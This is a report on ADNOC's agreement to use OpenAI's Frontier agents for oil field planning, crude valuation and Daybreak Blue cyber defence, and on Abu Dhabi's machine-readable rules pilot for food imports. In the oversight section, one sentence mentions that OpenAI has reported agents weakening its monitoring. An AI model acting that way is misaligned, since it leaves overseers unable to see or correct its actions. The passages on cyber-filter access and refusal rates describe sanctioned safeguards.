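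Outsiders will struggle to tell whether the project is on schedule without a date or interim targets. The companies have not disclosed who will own the agents or who will pay if an agent's mistake leads ADNOC to drill in the wrong place. The Yeshiva World's *AI PARTNERSHIP* (2026), a short report on an American news site, notes that ADNOC described both uses as intended capabilities.

OpenAI's models can use ADNOC's data without being retrained, because an agent on Frontier can fetch the records it needs while it works. This suits reports on wells and tables of costs. A seismic survey can be many terabytes, far more than a language model can read, so an agent would have to pass it to specialist software and use the results. ADNOC already has some of that software in ENERGYai, the agent programme that AIQ built for it. The new system will supplement ENERGYai, according to B.T.'s *Arabisk olieselskab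 indgår aftale med OpenAI* (2026), a Danish agency report based on ADNOC's press release.

B.T. also wrote that ADNOC would run the system on ChatGPT, which is probably a loose translation. ADNOC's post on X, quoted in webindia123's *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42* (2026), refers to OpenAI's GPT models running on computers in the UAE. ADNOC has separately introduced ChatGPT Enterprise to more than 40,000 employees, according to EconoTimes' *ADNOC Signs OpenAI Frontier Deal With G42, Gulf News Reports* (2026). The new training will therefore reach people who are used to chatbots, but checking an agent's plan for an oil field is harder, because an engineer may have to find one bad assumption among hundreds of reasonable ones.

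### Cybersecurity through Daybreak Blue

Agents that can reach well data, refinery schedules and trading systems give attackers a new way into all three. OpenAI's models can help defend these systems, but OpenAI normally blocks many cybersecurity requests because a newly found flaw is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Daybreak Blue removes those blocks for approved organisations, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Their security staff can then use the models to search software for flaws, study malware, investigate break-ins and check that fixes work.

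The models still refuse most offensive work. OpenAI tested them on advanced requests, such as linking several flaws into a working attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of the requests with the normal filters and 2 per cent with Daybreak Blue access. A specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95 per cent, but it belongs to a higher tier, Daybreak Red.

Daybreak Blue does not support testing whether an attacker could exploit a newly discovered flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). A company of ADNOC's size may find far more suspected flaws than it can repair at once, so it needs to know which are dangerous. ADNOC would have to learn this from its own testers, from another supplier or through Daybreak Red.

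OpenAI recommends running security agents in closed environments with no access to sensitive production systems. At an oil company, that would mean examining a copy of a refinery's control software instead of the live controls, where a mistake could stop the plant. Customers also need separate approval for the programme, according to OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Blue*. The programme's default model in September was GPT-5.6 Sol. ADNOC has not said whether the security work will stay in the UAE along with the planning agents, although a list of unrepaired flaws in an oil company's software is as sensitive as its geological data.

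In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who defend essential services (OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). ADNOC could plausibly qualify as a provider of essential services, but nothing in the public terms suggests it is getting a subsidy.

### How engineers plan an oil field

A field development plan sets out how a company will produce an oil or gas field: its wells, facilities, output over time, cost and expected return. Preparing one usually involves these steps:

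1. **Geological model.** Geologists combine seismic surveys, rock samples and measurements from wells into a three-dimensional grid. Each cell has values for porosity, the share of the rock that is empty space, and permeability, how easily fluids pass through it. Direct measurements exist only at the wells, so geologists estimate the rest and often make dozens of versions.
2. **Flow simulation.** A simulator calculates how oil, water and gas move between neighbouring cells as wells draw the pressure down. The basic rule is Darcy's law, which makes flow proportional to permeability and to the pressure difference, and inversely proportional to the fluid's viscosity. In a field that already produces, engineers adjust the model until it reproduces past output.
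3. **Wells.** Engineers choose how many to drill, where and in what order, and whether to inject water or gas to keep up the pressure.
4. **Facilities.** They size the pipelines, compressors and plants that separate oil from water and gas. These set a ceiling on output, however good the wells are.
5. **Economics.** Analysts combine the output forecast with costs, taxes and oil prices to estimate the plan's value.
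6. **Approval.** Managers and any partner companies review the plan before committing money to it.

The team returns to step 3 or 4 if step 5 gives a poor result, and may return to step 1 if a well provides new data. This process leads to the kind of decision ADNOC made for its offshore Upper Zakum field, where it agreed a development plan with its partners ExxonMobil and INPEX/JODCO to expand capacity in phases, according to Digital Refining's *ADNOC deepens energy partnerships with US energy companies*.

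The first job for OpenAI's agents is what ADNOC calls field master planning, which EconoTimes described as a joint assessment of stacked reservoirs, thousands of wells and hundreds of surface facilities. Stacked reservoirs lie one above another and often share pipelines and plants. According to The Culled Criterion, planning each reservoir separately can produce plans that are good individually but together need more gas compression than the shared plant can provide.

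Planning a field's reservoirs together is much harder than planning them separately. If a field has ten reservoirs with three possible plans each, planning them separately means examining 30 plans, while considering every combination means examining 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049. No team could study that many by hand, so software that quickly discards bad combinations could improve the plan as well as save time.

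### Could months become hours?

ADNOC expects the agents to prepare complex development plans in hours instead of months. Published research supports part of this, mainly for step 2. A conventional simulator solves equations for every cell at every point in time. Researchers can instead train a neural network on many completed simulations to predict the results directly. The trained network, called a surrogate model, is a fast approximation of the simulator.

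Tang, Liu and Durlofsky (2020) trained a surrogate on 1,500 simulations of a two-dimensional oil reservoir. It accurately predicted pressures, fluid movements and well output for versions of the geology not in its training data. Wen and colleagues (2023) built one to model underground carbon dioxide storage, a related problem, and reported that it made predictions nearly 700,000 times faster than existing methods.

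Suppose engineers want to test 200 well layouts on 50 versions of the geology, which takes 10,000 simulations. If each takes an hour, 100 computers would need a little over four days. A surrogate that takes one second per case would finish in under three hours on a single computer, though the 100 computers would first need 15 hours to run 1,500 simulations to train it.

The surrogate saves about three days in this example, but planning takes months. Simulations of a large field can take much longer than an hour, so the real saving could be greater. Even so, much of the planning time must go to collecting data, preparing simulator files, waiting for cost estimates, and passing results between geologists, engineers and economists who use different software. Language-model agents could plausibly help most with these tasks, because they can operate several programs and start each step as soon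 as the previous one finishes.

Researchers have also automated the choice of wells. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Field Development Optimization* (He et al., 2022) describes a system that was trained by developing many simulated fields and was rewarded for profitable plans. It could then plan a new case in seconds. But the cases were simple, with vertical wells in undeveloped fields and no injection of water or gas, and the system was reliable only for cases similar to those it had trained on. ADNOC's fields, by contrast, have produced oil for decades and have many kinds of well and shared facilities.

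Faster computing also cannot supply missing geological data. Carter and colleagues (2006) built a simple reservoir model with only three unknown values and adjusted it to match past production. Some versions that matched the past very well made poor forecasts, because different underground conditions can produce similar output for years. An agent could find hundreds of versions that fit the production history in an afternoon and still be unable to tell which is right. ADNOC might then need to drill another well.

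ADNOC's claim is therefore credible if it covers only drafting and comparing plans from a geological model that staff have already checked, but not if it also covers gathering new data and getting approval. ADNOC has not said which it means, or published a test in which engineers compared an agent's plan with their own.

ADNOC also expected ENERGYai to cut planning to weeks, and ADIPEC's *ADNOC’s agentic AI moment* lists development planning among that system's tasks. If ENERGYai had met the forecast on all of ADNOC's fields, planning would already take weeks without the new agents. The reference to months suggests that ENERGYai has shortened planning only partly, or that the two announcements measure different parts of the work.

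### What a faster plan is worth

Even if AI agents made planning instant, engineering and construction would still take years. ADNOC committed money to the Umm Shaif gas cap project in July 2026, and production should begin in 2030, according to Al Bayan's *أدنوك" تضخ 22.6 مليار درهم في "حقل أم الشيف* (2026). Faster planning also would not help contractors get prices from their suppliers. On the day of the OpenAI signing, MEED's *Adnoc Onshore gives more time for field facilities prices* (2026) reported that bidders had longer to price facilities for the Rumaitha and Shanayel fields, where ADNOC wants to sustain output at 45,000 barrels a day.

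An invented example puts a value on the time saved and on the quality of the decision. Companies compare plans by net present value, the value today of a project's future returns minus its cost. A 10 per cent discount rate treats $110 received in a year's time as worth $100 now. For a plan that costs *C* today and returns *R* at the end of each year for *n* years, the formula is:

NPV = −*C* + *R*/1.1 + *R*/1.1² + … + *R*/1.1ⁿ

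| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost today | $1.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Return | $300 million a year for six years | $480 million a year for five years |
| Net present value | About $307 million | About $320 million |
| Net present value if every return is 10% lower | About $176 million | About $138 million |

Plan B is slightly better on the original forecast. If returns fall by 10 per cent, both plans still make money, but Plan A is better by about $38 million. Plan B's profit falls more because it costs more and needs larger returns to recover that cost. Plan A becomes the better plan when returns are about 2.5 per cent below the forecast, which is a small error for any estimate that depends on oil prices and geology.

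Starting either plan six months earlier would be worth roughly $15 million at this discount rate, less than half of what the company would lose by choosing Plan B if returns turned out 10 per cent lower. Agents could therefore be worth more for testing each plan against many prices, costs and geological models than for delivering one plan sooner. They would also need to show engineers that Plan B's value was only $13 million higher, because the close ranking is the most important thing about the choice.

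### Valuing crude before extraction

In the second use, agents would continuously forecast supply, demand, prices and profit margins while the crude is still underground. According to EconoTimes, they would then assess how a decision in one part of ADNOC affects production, processing, refining, logistics, sales and trading.

Suppose ADNOC could export a barrel of crude for $70 or spend $8 refining it into fuels worth $82. Refining would leave $74, which is $4 more than exporting. If fuel prices then fell by 6 per cent and the price of crude held, refining would leave only about $69, and ADNOC should export the barrel. ADNOC's fields yield different grades of crude, so with enough warning it could also raise output of the more profitable grade and schedule maintenance at a field that produces another.

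Leaving oil in the ground to wait for a better price is hard to justify. At a 10 per cent discount rate, a barrel that earns $60 after costs today must earn at least $66 next year to make waiting worthwhile. If the wells and plants are at capacity next year, the postponed barrel may not be produced until the end of the field's life. If that is 20 years away, it would have to earn about $404. The agents would probably be more useful for choosing between grades, maintenance dates and customers than for deciding when to hold oil back.

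Oil companies have used mathematical models to plan refining and blending since the 1950s. ADNOC's agents would connect more departments and update the plans more often. A drilling team might now work from an annual price assumption while traders follow prices by the minute. If both used the same current forecast, the drilling team could avoid spending money on oil that the traders expect to sell at a poor margin.

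The obvious weakness is that oil prices are hard to forecast. No model could reliably have predicted the timing of the war with Iran, for example. Alquist and Kilian (2010) found in *What Do We Learn from the Price of Crude Oil Futures?* that futures prices predicted the future price of oil less accurately than assuming it would stay the same. AI may do better by processing more news, shipping data and satellite images, but rival traders can buy similar tools, and prices quickly come to reflect what they learn.

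ADNOC has better information about its own costs, stocks and maintenance than about the world price. An agent can use that information to respond sensibly to a price change it didn't predict, so linking departments is more promising than forecasting prices.

The link also spreads mistakes. When drilling, refining and trading teams make separate forecasts, some of their errors cancel out. If they all rely on one set of agents, a single error about demand in Asia could lead ADNOC to drill the wrong wells, refine the wrong crude and make losing trades at the same time. Running several forecasts with different assumptions would reduce that risk, but ADNOC would lose the single clear answer that makes the system attractive.

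### Was ADNOC the first energy company?

ADNOC's claim to be first depends on what it was the first to use, and the official texts refer sometimes to "frontier technology" and sometimes to the Frontier platform. Press reports also differ; *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI* (Gnana, 2026) mentions only "the technology", while *ADNOC partners with OpenAI, G42 to advance AI across energy operations* (TradeArabia, 2026) names the platform. MEED and Sky News Arabia both describe a product that connects agents and coordinates their work, which also fits the platform.

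The claim is probably true of Frontier, since OpenAI has named no earlier energy customer for the platform. It is very doubtful for OpenAI's technology in general, because an unnamed energy producer used OpenAI's agents before Frontier launched.

ADNOC was not the first oil company to use AI agents or language models in its operations. In 2024 BP signed a five-year agreement with the American software company Palantir to use language models that suggest courses of action to its staff. In November 2025 SLB, one of ADNOC's suppliers, launched Tela, an agent product for oil companies in general.

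Evidence from ADNOC itself also counts against the broader claim. Exactly a year before the OpenAI deal, in November 2025, it agreed with Microsoft to develop and deploy agents across its operations. The National's *Adnoc signs Microsoft deal to co-develop and deploy AI agents* (2025) also reported that a joint study by ADNOC and Microsoft found one in five energy companies already using agents for complex decisions. That share may be too high, because both companies have an interest in the technology and "agent" is a loose term. But even a much lower share would mean that many energy companies used agents before ADNOC.

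The same article credits ADNOC with being the first energy company to introduce generative AI company-wide, using Microsoft's Copilot in November 2023. JPT's *In Abu Dhabi, the Oil and Gas Industry Gets a Glimpse* reports that by late 2024 many of the largest oil companies had moved beyond deciding whether to adopt generative AI and were trying to expand its use in operations. A lead gained by using one supplier's platform may not last any longer than ADNOC's earlier one, and competitors can get similar results with other software.

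### "Oversight of consequential decisions"

ADNOC promises that its experts will "retain oversight of consequential decisions". Some coverage makes this sound stronger, including a Webindia123 article from the Indian news agency ANI, which reports that operational authority will stay with ADNOC's personnel. That would mean people make the decisions, while ADNOC's own wording could mean only that they watch and can step in.

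ADNOC has not defined which decisions are consequential, though a commitment to spend billions on a field clearly would be. A 1 per cent change in output at a single well is small, but the same change at every well in the UAE would amount to about 40,000 barrels a day, almost as much as ADNOC wants from Rumaitha and Shanayel together. If the company judges each action separately, agents could make a large decision through thousands of small steps that nobody has to approve.

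The form of oversight is just as unclear. An engineer might have to approve an action before it happens, have a limited time to stop it, or review a record of it the next day. Prior approval is practical for a field plan, which covers years of work and is rarely urgent. It is much harder for agents that revise market forecasts continuously, because a trading opportunity may disappear before someone has read the agent's explanation.

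People can also approve the final decision after an agent has already made the important choice. Suppose an agent compares 200 well layouts and presents the three it ranks highest, and managers discuss them for a month before picking one. The agent may have rejected the other 197 because it used a wrong drilling cost, but the managers have no reason to ask about them. To oversee the choice properly, engineers would need to check some of the rejected layouts and run the selected one through a conventional simulator.

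Speed makes this problem worse. Engineers who spend months planning learn how the plan works as they build it. If agents deliver a plan in hours, the engineers must either spend weeks understanding it, which loses much of the time saved, or approve something they understand less well. Detailed logs would help them trace the reasoning, although OpenAI has reported agents that weakened its monitoring.

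ADNOC also shares some decisions with its partners. At fields such as Upper Zakum, they pay part of the cost and have their own engineers and approval procedures. ExxonMobil may not accept a plan just because ADNOC's agent ranks it highest. It may also want a say in whether data from a shared field goes into OpenAI's models. The partners could be among the best checks on the system, since they have the expertise to challenge a plan and their own money at stake.

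A usable rule would name the person responsible and limit the money, barrels and safety risks that an agent can affect without approval, counting related actions together. ADNOC may have such rules internally, but the public promise doesn't include them.

### Oil output and emissions

Environmental campaigners object that AI of this kind helps companies extract more oil. Greenpeace's *Oil in the Cloud* (2020), a study of contracts between technology companies and oil producers, estimated that Microsoft's contract with ExxonMobil alone could lead to emissions equal to more than a fifth of Microsoft's annual carbon footprint. Two former Microsoft employees, Holly and Will Alpine, have since campaigned for technology companies to take responsibility for such "enabled emissions". These criticisms predate ADNOC's agreement with OpenAI but apply directly to it.

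ADNOC presents AI as a way to reduce emissions. In a joint announcement with Microsoft and two other companies, published by Abu Dhabi's renewable energy company, Masdar (2025), it said its agents would "drive efficiency and minimize emissions". ADNOC said this a year before the OpenAI agreement and did not address the campaigners' argument. Its target of net zero emissions by 2045 covers its own operations but not the burning of the oil and gas it sells.

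Better control of a compressor saves fuel and reduces emissions from each barrel. Fewer breakdowns can reduce flaring, the burning of unwanted gas, which often rises when a plant stops suddenly. But fewer breakdowns also mean more days of production. Field planning is aimed more directly at output, because its purpose is to find wells and facilities that recover more oil or do so more cheaply.

Campaigners concentrate on output because a small increase in it could cancel the emissions savings ADNOC attributes to AI. ADNOC credited AI with avoiding up to 1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2022 and 2023. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. If the saving was half a million tonnes a year, burning about 3,200 extra barrels a day, less than 0.1 per cent of the UAE's output, would cancel it.

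This comparison overstates the effect because it assumes that every extra barrel adds to the world's oil consumption. More oil from ADNOC lowers the price slightly, so some other producers sell less. If half of the extra oil replaced theirs, cancelling the saving would take about 6,400 extra barrels a day, still a tiny share of output.

ADNOC has a better argument in its low production emissions. It has long maintained that the oil the world still needs should come from the producers that emit the least per barrel. This argument works only if ADNOC's oil replaces other oil almost completely. Suppose ADNOC emits 10 kilograms less than a competitor in producing a barrel. If an extra ADNOC barrel fully replaced one of the competitor's, total emissions would fall by 10 kilograms. But burning a barrel releases about 430 kilograms, so total emissions would rise if even 3 per cent of the extra oil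 added to world consumption.

The UAE's departure from OPEC strengthens the argument that the agents will raise emissions. Under a quota, ADNOC could use a better plan to produce the same amount of oil at lower cost, but had little room to sell more. Now it can sell any extra oil a better plan yields. The agents could still cut emissions per barrel, but if they also make more of Abu Dhabi's oil profitable to produce, total emissions are likely to rise.

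## Government rules that AI systems can read

Machine-Readable Government is the only one of the four agreements with a system already in use. It aims to make computers apply written rules, a much older problem than ADNOC's. Lawyers and programmers were working on it decades before language models could help.

### Law written as code before 2026

Many legal rules are simple conditions. For example, if a household earns less than a certain amount, the council reduces its property tax. A programmer can write this as code, and a computer will apply it the same way every time. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London published *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, which turned much of that Act into code. Their program could work out whether someone was a citizen from the facts of their birth and parentage. It could not judge whether an applicant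 for naturalisation was of "good character", as the Act requires, so a person had to supply the answer.

In 2018 a team of New Zealand officials, lawyers and programmers tried to turn two existing laws, on property tax rebates and holiday pay, into code. Their report, *Better Rules for Government*, recommended that policy staff, legal drafters and programmers write new rules together, because laws were hard to code if they hadn't been written with that in mind. In *Legislation as Code for New Zealand* (2021), Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes argued that a coded law is only somebody's interpretation of the law, so courts must stay free to find the code wrong.

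The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gave the idea a name and a wider audience. Its paper *Cracking the Code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020) described "Rules as Code", in which a government publishes an official coded version of a rule alongside the text. Without an official version, every bank, payroll company and public office has to write its own, and these may conflict.

Laws are hard to code partly because of how lawyers write them. A statute usually gives a general rule first and puts the exceptions in later articles, while most programming languages lead programmers to rearrange these into one long chain of conditions, which makes it hard for a lawyer to compare the code with the statute. Catala, a language that Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko introduced in 2021, lets programmers keep the law's order by writing each piece of code under the article it comes from and adding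 exceptions separately. When the three coded the French rules on family benefits, they found a bug in the government's official software.

Careful people can code the same law differently. In *Converting Copyright Legislation into Machine-Executable Code* (2021), Witt and colleagues asked legally trained coders to translate parts of Australian copyright law into code. The results were more alike when the coders first agreed on the key terms, but they still interpreted the law differently. Any comparison of a language model's translation errors with human work therefore has to account for disagreement among the human translators.

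The UAE's federal government went further in April 2025 and announced that it would use AI to help write laws. It created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to connect federal and local laws with court rulings and public services, so that AI could track a law's effects and suggest amendments. The Financial Times reported that the government expected this to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent. Abu Dhabi's project with OpenAI is more modest, because it applies rules that people have already made.

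### What Abu Dhabi means by an AI-native government

Under its digital strategy, Abu Dhabi aims to have an AI-native government by 2027 and to run every government system on a "sovereign" cloud, meaning one the emirate controls. Ahmed Al Kuttab, chairman of the Department of Government Enablement (DGE), described a government with AI at the heart of every decision and service, according to Bayoumi (2026), in *%95 نسبة إنجاز موظفي حكومة أبوظبي التدريب على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The department expects the strategy to add more than AED 24 billion (about $6.5 billion) to the emirate's GDP by 2027 and to create over 5,000 jobs.

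Residents mostly meet this policy through TAMM, an app that combines more than 1,170 services. Wesam Lootah of the DGE told Yovchev (2026), in *TAMM & AI in Government*, that it has over 4.5 million users and handles more than 17 million transactions a year, 96 per cent of them "autonomously". The other 4 per cent amounts to about 680,000 transactions a year. "Autonomously" probably includes a lot of ordinary automation, since an app can take payment for a parking fine without AI.

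Since October 2025 a TAMM feature called AutoGov has also renewed licences, paid bills and booked routine health appointments for people who authorise it. Ruba Al Hassan, another director general at the department, said that after giving her consent she would never have to think about her car registration again. Rashid (2026) noted in *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* that the scheme depends on people being comfortable with the government acting for them. In a 2026 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 86 per cent of people in the UAE trusted their government to do the right thing, compared with 53 per cent across 28 other countries. Some respondents may have answered cautiously, because the UAE punishes public criticism of the state.

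AutoGov is optional, but consent is less clear in health care, where Abu Dhabi's rules allow clinics to share medical records through a central exchange without written consent. Rashid could not establish whether patients can refuse AI analysis of those records and still have doctors use them for treatment. New Zealand and France had both tried the rule-checking part of the arrangement, so Stanciuc (2026), in *Abu Dhabi’s AI-native government runs daily life*, went too far in calling the whole arrangement a model "no democracy can copy". But few democracies could make so many departments share data so quickly.

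The published numbers make progress hard to measure. Abu Dhabi Media Office (2025) reported more than 100 uses of AI in more than 40 government bodies. A year later Lootah gave the same two figures and said more than 200 further uses were in development. Either the department had not updated its count or few of the planned uses had gone live.

The training figures have a similar problem. By autumn 2025 more than 95 per cent of the government's 30,000-plus employees had completed AI training, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, and the department repeated that figure in August 2026. In October it announced another large programme, AiNative, which is also open to the public, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi launches major training programme to teach AI skills* (2026). Gulf News gave the target as 20,000 government employees by the end of 2026, and CairoScene as 23,000 by 2027, with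 OpenAI and Microsoft among the course's developers. If nearly all employees already had "comprehensive" training, either the new course must be more advanced or the earlier training was fairly basic.

Senior staff have begun to build agents themselves. At a two-day meeting in November, more than 200 leaders from 46 government bodies made over 250 AI agents, according to Al Ittihad's *أبوظبي تؤهّل القيادات الحكومية لتسريع التحوّل القائم على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). This suggests that the tools are easy to use, but agents built so quickly may never do any real work. The federal government separately plans to train over 80,000 employees to use agents, with help from nine technology companies (Ata, 2026, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*).

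### From a written rule to an official's decision

Machine-Readable Government works in four steps:

1. The government and its contractors translate the chosen rules into a structured form. Each requirement becomes a separate item with its conditions, its exceptions and a link to the clause it came from.
2. When an application arrives, the system compares the facts in it with each requirement that applies.
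3. The system reports a finding for each requirement and attaches the clause behind it, so that an official can look up the original wording.
4. An official reads the assessment and makes the decision, for which the official stays accountable.

The government has not explained how much of this a language model does, although the system's accuracy depends on it. A model could help write the code once, and lawyers would check it before ordinary software applied it to every case. Or the model could read the structured rules together with each application and reach its own finding. A model can read a scanned certificate in an unfamiliar layout, which ordinary software can't, but it may reach different findings on identical cases, where ordinary software would always give the same answer.

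The official text refers to "real-time model computation" on chips in the UAE, so a model evidently does some work on each application. The model might only extract dates and product names from documents and leave the comparison to ordinary code, which would be the safer design.

Translating the rules has uses beyond checking applications. With many departments' rules in one format, software can search for conflicts, such as two permits that each require the applicant to have the other first. Officials could also run last year's applications through a proposed rule to see how many would have failed. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026) describes both uses. They carry little risk, because a mistake would mislead officials discussing policy rather than an applicant. They could also be the most valuable part of the project.

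The same article lists construction permits, business and freelance licences, access to data, personnel rules and procurement as planned applications. It also reports that the system is not meant to make decisions on its own in high-stakes areas, or where the outcome materially affects someone's rights, eligibility or access to essential services. But a freelance licence determines whether a person may legally work for themselves, so either this limit covers such licences and an official has to judge each application properly, or the government is reading "materially" narrowly.

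CairoScene adds that use cases are "currently active across 40 government entities". The department gives the same count for AI of every kind, so the figure almost certainly does not refer to Machine-Readable Government.

### The food import pilot

The Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority is responsible for ensuring that food in the emirate is fit to eat. According to the UAE government's public guidance, importers must provide documents with full details of the food, and packages must have clear labels that can't be removed. Much of the checking consists of comparing these documents and labels with a list of requirements, which makes it a sensible first test. It also helps that the rules are detailed, the applicants are mostly companies, and inspectors can still examine the food itself.

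Inception42 signed the agreements for the other three projects and helped build the pilot, so it has a role in all four. The government owns the data that the system generates, and nobody may use it to train AI models. A senior official told Essaid that the partnership with OpenAI began early in 2026 (*OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, 2026). OpenAI introduced inference in the UAE only in August, so the pilot had been running in its present form for about three months at most when the parties announced it.

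The most quoted benefit is speed. Essaid's headline says processing times will fall "from days to minutes", while CairoScene wrote more cautiously that routine approvals that used to take days of manual review "could be" ready in minutes, at any hour. This is a forecast for routine approvals in general, not a result from the pilot. The government has published no average time before or after, no number of applications and no error rate.

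The real saving could be smaller for several reasons. An application that takes three days may need only 20 minutes of an official's attention and spend the rest of the time in a queue. AI would shorten the 20 minutes, but the queue would disappear only if officials kept up with the decisions. The promised service at any hour also depends on officials, because an importer whose application is assessed at 3 a.m. must wait until morning unless someone is on duty to approve it. Laboratory tests and physical inspections will take as long as before.

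Some importers also already had a fast route. According to Abu Dhabi Customs, it and the authority keep a "Golden List" of foods with a strong compliance record, which go through simplified procedures so that inspectors can concentrate on riskier products. If the pilot mainly handles such low-risk foods, it should be compared with those procedures, not a full manual review. Customs also launched its own generative AI tools for clearance in October 2025 (Abu Dhabi Customs, 2025), so faster clearance at the border might not be entirely due to OpenAI.

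### A worked example: half the shelf life

An invented rule shows what the system would have to do. Suppose that imported food must have at least half of its shelf life left when it arrives. As a formula, the software calculates:

share left = (expiry date − arrival date) ÷ (expiry date − production date)

A shipment of biscuits made on 1 March and expiring on 1 September arrives on 15 June. It has 78 days of its 184-day shelf life left, or 42 per cent, so it fails. To pass, it had to arrive by 1 June, with 92 days left. The official would see the result, the three dates and a link to the shelf-life clause.

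Even this rule leaves questions that somebody has to answer before a computer can apply it. Many labels give only a month. If the biscuits were marked "March" and "September", the result would depend on which days the programmer chose:

| Days assumed for a label with months only | Days left on 15 June | Full shelf life | Share left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March to 1 September | 78 | 184 | 42% | Fail |
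| 1 March to 30 September | 107 | 213 | 50.2% | Pass |
| 31 March to 30 September | 107 | 183 | 58% | Pass |

The meaning of "arrives" is also uncertain. If the ship docks on 30 May and an inspector opens the container on 4 June, the biscuits have 51 per cent of their shelf life left on the first date and 48 per cent on the second. Experienced officials probably follow an unwritten custom in such cases. Translating the rule forces the government to choose a definition, which is useful as long as lawyers make the choice knowingly and publish it. The danger is that a programmer or a language model makes the choice without anyone noticing.

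Under a second clause, an official may admit food with less shelf life left if refusing it would cause a serious shortage and the food is safe to eat. During the war with Iran, ships bound for the Gulf faced long delays, so food could easily have arrived too old to meet the rule when the country most needed it. Code can calculate how many weeks of biscuits the shops have, but it can't determine whether running out would be "serious", or whether the answer should be different for baby formula.

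The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic example of this problem in 1958. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. The government could define a serious shortage as less than 30 days' supply so that the computer could apply the clause. But that would be a new and stricter rule, and an official could no longer respond to a case its drafters had not foreseen.

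Unlike the nationality program of 1986, a language model can give a well-argued opinion on whether a shortage is serious, but the clause leaves the choice to an official who is accountable for it. The system should mark the shelf-life requirement as failed, note that an exception may apply, and pass the case on without a recommendation. A good translation therefore needs "refer to a person" as a third result, alongside pass and fail.

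### How accurately language models handle legal rules

Researchers at Georgetown University's Beeck Center tested language models on American rules for food aid and public health insurance in *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025). They asked models to explain the rules, to extract the conditions from official documents and to write code that applied them. The models did better with detailed instructions, a template to fill in and simple rules. Ordinary chatbots gave mixed results, including wrong and misleading answers. The researchers concluded that models can speed up the translation of rules into code but that people must review the output.

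Applying a long set of rules directly was harder. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), Bock and colleagues gave leading models all the information needed to complete simplified American tax returns, and the models got fewer than a third right. They misread tax tables, made arithmetic errors and misjudged who qualified for tax relief. *RuleArena* (2025), by Zhou and colleagues, found similar faults with airline baggage fees, basketball transfer rules and taxes. Models confused similar rules, and sometimes chose the right rule but miscalculated. They did much better when separate tools handled the mathematics and logic.

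That improvement supports the division of work described above. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested this division on tax law in *Enabling Equitable Access to Trustworthy Financial Reasoning*. The model turned the facts of each case into a formal description, and a logic program calculated the tax. The system did much better when the researchers gave it the law already written as code and examples of correctly described cases. They estimated that its cost, including penalties for mistakes, could fall well below what Americans pay on average to file their taxes.

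Newer models are also much better at legal questions that need little calculation. Posner and Saran reported in *Silicon Formalism* (2026) that GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time in a test case about which state's law applied to an accident. American federal judges given the same case in an earlier experiment did so about half the time. The judges may have been bending the law towards an outcome they thought fair, which is arguably desirable when applying a clause about serious shortages, though not when checking biscuits.

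Consistency is separate from accuracy. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put 500 hard legal questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Even on settings meant to make the answers as repeatable as possible, the models sometimes changed which side they favoured when asked exactly the same question again. The questions came from real court disputes, so they were far harder than applying a shelf-life rule, and the models were older than any now in use in the UAE.

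None of these experiments used food import rules, and most used American law in English. The official text of UAE law is in Arabic, so Abu Dhabi's translators have to capture the Arabic wording or risk adding a second layer of interpretation. Current models could plausibly check dates and documents more accurately than a tired official. The government could test this cheaply by giving a few hundred old applications to the system and to two officials working separately, then having a third official examine every disagreement.

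### Officials who trust the computer too much

Abu Dhabi's main safeguard is that officials make the final decisions, but this works only if they notice when the system is wrong. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite evidence that should raise doubts "automation bias".

In 2014, Polish job centres introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The software might have been right nearly every time, so the low rate does not prove bias. But the rate at which officials overrule a system limits how many of its mistakes they can correct. If the software was wrong in 3 per cent of cases and clerks changed 0.6 per cent, they corrected at most one mistake in five.

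Experimental results are less alarming. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands, the largest with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because they took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. People who follow an algorithm no more often than an expert may also still follow it too often.

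People can catch mistakes when they have other information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff at an American child welfare hotline while a technical fault was producing wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong. They had spoken to the callers and could look up families' records, so they did not depend on the score alone. An Abu Dhabi official who sees only the finished assessment has no independent information about the shipment.

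Training people to use AI does not fully protect them from its errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from ChatGPT on six invented patients. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to judge an AI system's answers. Doctors who got correct advice scored about 85 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73 per cent. The trial was small and tested doctors, not officials, but officials trained in Abu Dhabi's large programmes could have the same weakness.

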